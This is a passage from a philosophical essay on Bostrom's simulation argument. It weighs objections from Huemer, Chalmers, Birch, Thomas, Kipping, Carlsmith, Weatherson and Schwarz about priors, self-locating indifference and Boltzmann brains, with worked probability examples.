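So the answer depends on the size of Huemer's penalty, which he has not estimated. If experiences were as random as the pixels, the share of simulations that portray ordinary life would be too small for any realistic number of simulations to make up for it. But Huemer prefers to reason from the simulators' purposes and abilities. His list of other purposes makes it plausible that fewer than 1 simulation in 99 would portray ordinary life, but I don't think it could support a figure as low as 1 in 99 million. Caplan's question of why the probability should be low, and not just lower, therefore matters more here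 than it did for a single brain in a vat.

The thousandth of a simulation in the bottom row is an average. If each simulation independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing lives like ours, about 999 out of 1,000 such worlds contain no simulated lives like ours, and nearly all of the rest contain one simulated set alongside the unsimulated one. Self-locating indifference within each world then gives a probability of about 1 in 2,000 that I am a sim.

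More importantly, we don't know which row we are in. If you think the top and bottom rows are equally probable, and your experiences don't favor either, you should be about 50 percent confident that you are a sim, because you almost certainly are in one case and almost certainly aren't in the other. Chalmers makes a similar calculation for doubts about consciousness and motives. If you think there is only a 10 percent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible, and an independent 10 percent chance that unsimulated people would create many of them, there is still a 1 percent chance that most humanlike beings are sims. To reach a much lower probability, you have to be very confident that something prevents the simulations.

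### Would a simulated world be an illusion?

Chalmers argues that the simulation hypothesis, despite its apparent resemblance to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, isn't a skeptical scenario, because most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation, one that simulates a whole universe in great detail. On this view, which he calls simulation realism, tables exist in such a world, though they are made of bits at some deeper level. As Schwarz explains the idea, there are trees if something plays the right causal role, connecting it with other things and with our experiences in the way we expect of trees. If so, someone who learned that we live in a simulation would learn something surprising about what trees are made of.

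In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to commentators, Chalmers reports that the philosopher Terry Horgan rejects simulation realism and holds that the experiences of a being in a simulation are systematically false. Schwarz isn't convinced by Chalmers's arguments for simulation realism, but he doesn't rule it out.

Simulation realism is also harder to apply to small simulations. Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one that contains a single city, where anyone who leaves disappears and later returns with false memories of having been elsewhere. Chalmers replies that convincing memories of a trip to San Francisco, or of a long video call with someone there, would require a detailed model of the city or the person, so the small simulation would soon have to become a large one. A "tiny" simulation, such as one of a person thinking alone in a room for a few minutes, avoids this problem but contains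 very few people. If there were a million times as many tiny simulations as large ones, and each large one contained billions of people, people in large simulations would still outnumber those in tiny ones by about a thousand to one. Chalmers is tentative about this argument, and allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are sims, our simulation is small.

If simulation realism is true, it weakens the part of Huemer's case that relies on the envatted brain's experiences not corresponding to the objects around it. In a simulation that computes a whole world from simulated laws, experiences would correspond to lasting structures inside the computer. A simulated table would hold up a simulated glass for much the same reason that an ordinary table holds up an ordinary one. But if the simulators fill in details only when someone looks and repair mistakes by editing memories, as Bostrom expects,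 the table behaves normally because the simulators keep it that way. These shortcuts reduce the computing power each simulation needs, which supports Bostrom's argument by allowing more simulations to be run, but they also make the simulations more like Huemer's vat.

Even if sims have mostly true beliefs, that is not enough to make the simulation hypothesis serious in Huemer's sense. On Chalmers's view, sims who lived as octopuses under strange laws of nature could also have mostly true beliefs about their world. So the bare claim that we live in a simulation still gives us little reason to expect the world we have, and it fails the same test as the broad vat hypothesis.

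Bostrom's version does better. If many civilizations simulate their own past, there will be many sims whose lives resemble those of people at our stage of history. Simply assuming that civilizations do this would again only move the problem elsewhere, but we can look for evidence about it. As Bostrom points out, if we discovered dangers that destroy nearly every advanced civilization, claim 1 would become more probable and the simulation hypothesis less so. If we came close to technological maturity without meeting any such danger, the opposite would happen. This evidence is less direct than the backward motion of Mars was for Copernicus, but it does more than show that the hypothesis is compatible with our experiences.

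Schwarz would still resist, because he says that even if our beliefs about tables and trees are true in some simulations, those simulations add a layer of reality that we can't observe. He takes them no more seriously than the idea that the café he is sitting in is full of angels made of ectoplasm that don't interact with ordinary matter. The comparison is fair if someone proposes a simulation for no reason. But Bostrom claims that our own physics and technology give us some reason to think that sims might outnumber people, and nobody has similar evidence about angels. The simulation hypothesis could therefore be serious by Huemer's test, provided we can still trust this evidence once we suspect that we are sims.

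## Can we trust the evidence that there are many simulations?

Large numbers of sims can outweigh a low likelihood only if we have reason to think the sims exist. Bostrom's reason comes partly from what physics implies about the power of future computers. But we learned our physics by observing our world, and if that world is a simulation, the computers running it may obey different laws.

### Trusting physics but not your own hands

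Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom has to trust some of our evidence and doubt the rest for no good reason. Bostrom needs our observations to be good evidence about the ultimate limits of computing. But he also needs them to be no evidence about whether we have physical hands made of flesh, because his bland indifference principle applies only to people who can't tell whether they are sims. In Bostrom's analogy, you estimate your chance of carrying a stretch of DNA from the percentage of people who carry it. If that DNA gave people red hair, you would look in a mirror instead.

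Suppose Bostrom concedes that I can tell my hands are physical. One of his three claims must still be true, if the third says only that most people with experiences like ours are sims. But the large number of sims would no longer be a reason to think I am one.

Bostrom could instead argue without assuming that our evidence about computing is accurate, as he does in his FAQ. He argues that if we are sims, the third claim is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is accurate and the original argument works. This preserves the conclusion that at least one of the three claims is true, but it doesn't establish how probable it is that we are sims. The second case can't raise that probability, because it assumes that we aren't.

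Birch illustrates the difficulty by changing the DNA example. A doctor tells you that 60 percent of people carry the DNA, but doctors reliably tell the truth about this only to people who don't carry it. Birch doubts that you must still be at least 60 percent confident that you are a carrier. A calculation with made-up numbers supports his doubt. Suppose the true figure is 60 percent, and doctors give carriers one of ten figures at random, including 60 percent. Then you are ten times as likely to hear "60 percent" if you aren't a carrier as if you are, and the probability that you are one drops to about 13 percent. In practice you wouldn't know the true figure, so your answer would also depend on how probable you thought the other figures were.

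One might reply that sims can work out a minimum for the computing power outside the simulation, since a real computer must be as powerful as any virtual computer it runs. Birch answers that the simulators could make it seem that there are powerful computers just by giving one observer the right experiences. A sim could be sure only that someone was able to run at least one simulation, which is not enough for Bostrom's argument.

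Birch accepts that I could sometimes doubt who I am without doubting what the world is like. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a person and a brain in a vat whose experiences are identical. If the person has learned the truth about physics, the brain has the same true beliefs, so I can trust the physics without knowing which of the two I am. But this works only because their experiences match. If bananas look a different color to the brain, I have to doubt what color bananas are. Similarly, I can trust my evidence about computing only if sims generally get accurate evidence about it, and Birch sees no reason to think that simulators would provide it.

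Ancestor simulations are a partial answer to this, because a simulation of the twenty-first century with the wrong physics would be a poor reconstruction. But we would still need a reason to think that most sims with lives like ours are in ancestor simulations rather than in simulations that mislead them about physics.

### What if I assume that I am not a sim?

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids the charge of selective skepticism by first assuming that I am unsimulated. I can then use ordinary evidence about computing to estimate the number of sims per unsimulated person. Thomas counts only people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. The expected ratio can be high even if there are probably no sims, just as a lottery ticket that will probably win nothing can have a high expected payout.

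Thomas proves that the odds that I am a sim are at least as high as this expected ratio:

P(I am a sim) / P(I am unsimulated) ≥ the expected number of sims per unsimulated person, given that I am unsimulated

The proof relies on self-locating indifference. For any ratio r of sims to unsimulated people, "the ratio is r and I am a sim" is r times as probable as "the ratio is r and I am unsimulated". The odds that I am a sim are the total probability of the first kind of case, over every r, divided by the total for the second kind, and this equals the expected ratio. The odds could be higher because I might be a sim in a world where no unsimulated person lives on anything like our Earth.

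Suppose there are either no sims or 1,000 for each unsimulated person. Given that I am unsimulated, the chance that there are many sims is 1 percent, so the expected ratio of sims to unsimulated people is 10. Then for every 99 parts of probability that there are no sims, there is 1 part that there are many sims and I am unsimulated, and 1,000 parts that I am a sim. The odds that I am a sim are therefore 1,000 to 100, or 10 to 1.

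But the result is very different if 1 percent is the probability of the world with many sims without assuming that I am unsimulated.

| Possibility | If 1% is the chance given that I am unsimulated | If 1% is the overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| No sims; I am unsimulated | 9.0% | 99% |
| Many sims; I am unsimulated | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Many sims; I am a sim | 90.9% | 0.999% |

Thomas's inequality holds in both columns. In the second column, the chance of many sims given that I am unsimulated is about 1 in 100,000, so the expected ratio is about 0.01.

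Suppose an infallible oracle told you that you were unsimulated. In either column, this would count heavily against the world with many sims, since nearly everyone there would hear the opposite. Which column is right depends on whether the ordinary forecast of 1 percent is what you should believe before or after hearing from the oracle. An engineer who studies trends in computing assumes that we are in the original history, which suggests "after" and favors Thomas. But the engineer has probably never thought about being a sim, and might revise the forecast after doing so.

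The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the forecast should change. In his view, Thomas accepts the simulation argument's lesson that I am very unlikely to be unsimulated if there are many sims, but does not apply it to the forecast. Thomas responds to the lesson by becoming almost certain that I am a sim, while keeping the forecast of 1 percent for the case in which I am not. I could instead become much less confident that there will be many sims if I am unsimulated. Self-locating indifference allows either response, because it only compares people in the same world.

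We could decide the matter by adding a rule that makes each world more probable in proportion to how many people in it could be me. The second column would then turn into the first. But this rule can have strange results. In a version of one of Carlsmith's examples, an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, every government has banned simulations, and our best science says that computers can't simulate brains. Forecasters who assume that we are unsimulated still see one chance in a billion that we will somehow create a billion billion sims for each of us. The expected ratio is a billion, so by Thomas's argument the odds are a billion to one that we are sims. That seems a good reason to question whether we should use an ordinary forecast in Thomas's formula.

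### Starting with the worlds

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, assigns probabilities to the worlds first. He gives equal prior probability to the hypothesis that civilizations run simulations of this kind and the hypothesis that nobody does. If the first is true, there are N simulated realities and one unsimulated one, so:

P(we are in a simulation) = 1/2 × N / (N + 1)

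With 1,000 simulations, the probability that we are simulated is 49.95 percent, and it stays below one half however many simulations there are. Kipping concludes that we are more likely to be unsimulated, perhaps only slightly. But the limit is one half only because the priors are equal. If the hypothesis that there are simulations had a prior of 1 percent, the limit would be 1 percent, and with a prior of 90 percent it would be 90 percent. Kipping allows that equal priors may give too much weight to the more complex hypothesis.

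Kipping also says that if we started to run such simulations ourselves, we would almost certainly be sims. Thomas argues that this doesn't follow. Suppose an original civilization creates 100 simulated worlds, and each of those creates 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, only 101 contain simulations, and the original is one of them. If the worlds have equal populations, discovering simulations in your world lowers the odds that you are a sim from 10,100:1 to 100:1.

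The discovery would also count in favor of our being sims, because it would refute the hypothesis that nobody runs simulations. The overall effect depends on how often simulated civilizations run simulations of their own. Bostrom suggests that simulators might prevent this to save computing power. If they always did, our running a simulation would show that we were not simulated.

### Squid people and missing books

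Carlsmith distinguishes two types of simulation argument. According to the first, our picture of the world contains many people I could be, and I can't tell which one I am. Suppose ten people, nine of them sims, wake up in identical white rooms with randomly drawn numbers on their hands. If I am one of the ten, I should be about 90 percent confident that I am a sim. But if I know that the nine sims are squid people with tentacles, I can tell that I am not a sim by looking at my arms.

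Suppose that the government allows our descendants to simulate only squid people. There may be vastly more sims than humans, but no sim will have arms like mine, so I can tell that I am not a sim. Carlsmith thinks that realistic ancestor simulations raise the same problem. The simulators will get some details wrong, and they will probably have no record of which books are on my shelf. If so, on our ordinary picture of the future, no sim will see this bookshelf, and I can again tell that I am not a sim.

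Carlsmith isn't convinced that this argument proves one is unsimulated. If it worked, a sim with exactly my experiences would give me reason to worry, but a sim who saw a slightly different pattern of random specks of light would not. He therefore prefers the second type of argument, which compares different worlds with a similar structure.

Imagine that, before having any experiences, you consider a world with one original twenty-first century and nine simulated ones. Someone shows you a photograph of a bookshelf from one of the ten. Nothing about the books suggests that they belong to the original, so you think the photograph is equally likely to come from any of them. If you later find yourself in front of that bookshelf, you should be 90 percent confident that you are a sim. Even the squid example becomes worrying, because humans who will simulate squids may be no more probable than humans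 who wrongly expect to simulate squids and are themselves simulated by another species.

The second type of argument depends on prior probabilities, so Huemer's claim applies here. The bookshelf is equally likely to be in any of the ten histories only because we stipulated that all ten are realistic twenty-first centuries. If nine of them could be simulations of anything, the bookshelf would be much more likely to be in the original. Carlsmith reasons the same way about the hypothesis that nothing exists except my mind. That hypothesis has to cover every possible series of experiences, so our stable and coherent ones count heavily against it.

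Large numbers of sims could still outweigh a low likelihood, as in the example of a million simulations. Comparing worlds also raises the same problem as applying indifference to cubes of unknown size, because two worlds can be similar under one description and quite different under another. Carlsmith admits that he has no exact rule for choosing the description.

### Do we have to be indifferent?

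All these calculations assume self-locating indifference. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) considers four readings of Bostrom's indifference principle and argues that none of them supports Bostrom's conclusion. We can't apply the principle to every property, because you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that you do. Restricting it to properties you aren't sure you have doesn't help either.

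Suppose you know that more than 90 percent of humanlike beings are sims, and that last night you stubbed your toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings, something probably nobody else has ever done. Weatherson calls someone a "suman" if they are either a human who has had this experience or a sim who hasn't. Since almost nobody has had it, nearly all sims are sumans, and sumans make up more than 85 percent of the population. If you match your confidence that you are a sim and your confidence that you are a suman to these percentages, you must be at least 75 percent confident that you are a sim who did not have the experience, even though you know you had it.

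The obvious reply is that the stubbed toe is relevant to whether you are a suman but not to whether you are a sim. Weatherson answers that Bostrom has to establish this. You may have no reason to think that your evidence is more likely for a human than for a sim, but that doesn't give you a reason to think that it is equally likely for both. Your evidence may also include more than your experiences. If seeing a dagger provides different evidence from seeing a simulated one, humans have evidence that sims lack, even if sims can't tell that they lack it. Weatherson concludes that you may rationally be confident that you are human even if you know that most humanlike beings are sims.

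Bostrom replied in 2005, in an article also called *The Simulation Argument*. According to Birch, he agrees that the principle applies only before we take our evidence into account. Thomas reports that Bostrom answers the point about daggers by saying that if nearly everyone's perceptions are misleading in some respect, we can't take our own at face value. Bostrom had also argued in his original paper that if everyone with experiences like mine were a sim, I could deduce that I was one. So as the fraction of sims approaches 100 percent, my confidence should approach certainty.

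This is a good objection to someone who would stay confident of being unsimulated as long as the fraction of people who are sims was below 100 percent. But it doesn't show that my confidence that I am a sim should always equal that fraction. Suppose I start out treating any given unsimulated person as 1,000 times as likely to be me as any given sim. If 99 percent of people are sims, the odds are still about 10 to 1 that I am unsimulated. If 99.99 percent are sims, the odds are about 10 to 1 that I am a sim. My confidence that I am a sim still approaches certainty as the fraction approaches 100 percent, as Bostrom requires, but it stays below the fraction.

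The disagreement about evidence also affects Thomas's argument. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but simulators could save effort by making it merely look that way. If Thomas counts only people whose universe really is vast and mostly lifeless, few of them may be sims. If Thomas also counts people whose universe merely looks that way, the argument may leave out evidence that I am not simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that if the appearances alone make it likely that I am a sim, perhaps I don't know that the universe is as it seems.

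### Schwarz and the Boltzmann brains

Schwarz rejects self-locating indifference outright. His two premises about simulations, a low prior and a low likelihood, are much like Huemer's two objections to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis. But Huemer relies on a low prior only against the narrow version of that hypothesis, whereas Schwarz gives all skeptical scenarios a negligible prior.

His reason, which resembles the one about black ravens, is that we shouldn't take seriously a world that is just like ours until tomorrow, when everything turns into plum jam, even though that world fits all our evidence. Since deceived and undeceived people can live in the same world, he concludes that we shouldn't be indifferent between them either.

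He supports this with the example of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of matter, complete with false memories. Chalmers (2024) notes that Peter Godfrey-Smith also compares them with sims. Let Physics be everything we think we know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet, and suppose it implies that there are probably many Boltzmann brains with experiences just like mine. If I am a Boltzmann brain, Physics is false. But Schwarz says that, given Physics, indifference makes it very probable that I am one. He infers that Physics must be improbable, so we have to give up either indifference or our trust in science.

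This derivation contains a mistake. If Physics includes the claim that I live on a planet, it rules out my being a Boltzmann brain, so the probability that I am one, given Physics, is zero rather than high, provided that Physics has a nonzero prior probability. Indifference doesn't imply otherwise, because it applies only to the people I could still be, given Physics.

We can repair the argument by separating what Physics implies about the world from what it implies about me. Suppose a theory of the universe implies that there are a million Boltzmann brains with my experiences for each planet-dweller who has them. Given only this theory, indifference makes the odds a million to 1 that I am a Boltzmann brain. So the probability that the theory is true and I live on a planet is below one in a million, much as Schwarz wanted. But someone who is sure they live on a planet can reject this theory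 and still keep indifference and most of science. The equivalent response to the simulation argument is to deny that there are many sims, for example by accepting one of Bostrom's first two claims.

Schwarz admits that his low prior begs the question against anyone who believes we are in a simulation, and says that we shouldn't try to meet skeptics on their own ground. That is reasonable when a skeptic offers only a possibility, but Bostrom starts from our own beliefs about physics and technology. To answer him, Schwarz needs a prior low enough to outweigh the number of sims.

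Schwarz also concedes that if Chalmers's simulation realism is true, our methods could be reliable about what exists, such as tables and computers, and go wrong only about what doesn't, such as a further layer of reality. An argument for many simulations that relied only on beliefs about what exists would then not undermine itself. Schwarz therefore allows that it may be coherent to believe on empirical grounds that we are sims, though he still finds it implausible.

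Birch could answer that even if our beliefs about simulated computers are true, they may be weak evidence about computers outside the simulation. A thorough simulation would give us better evidence than one that only faked appearances, because the simulators' machine would have to perform all the computations that our computers do. But so far it would only have had to match the computers we have built, and none of those could run an ancestor simulation.
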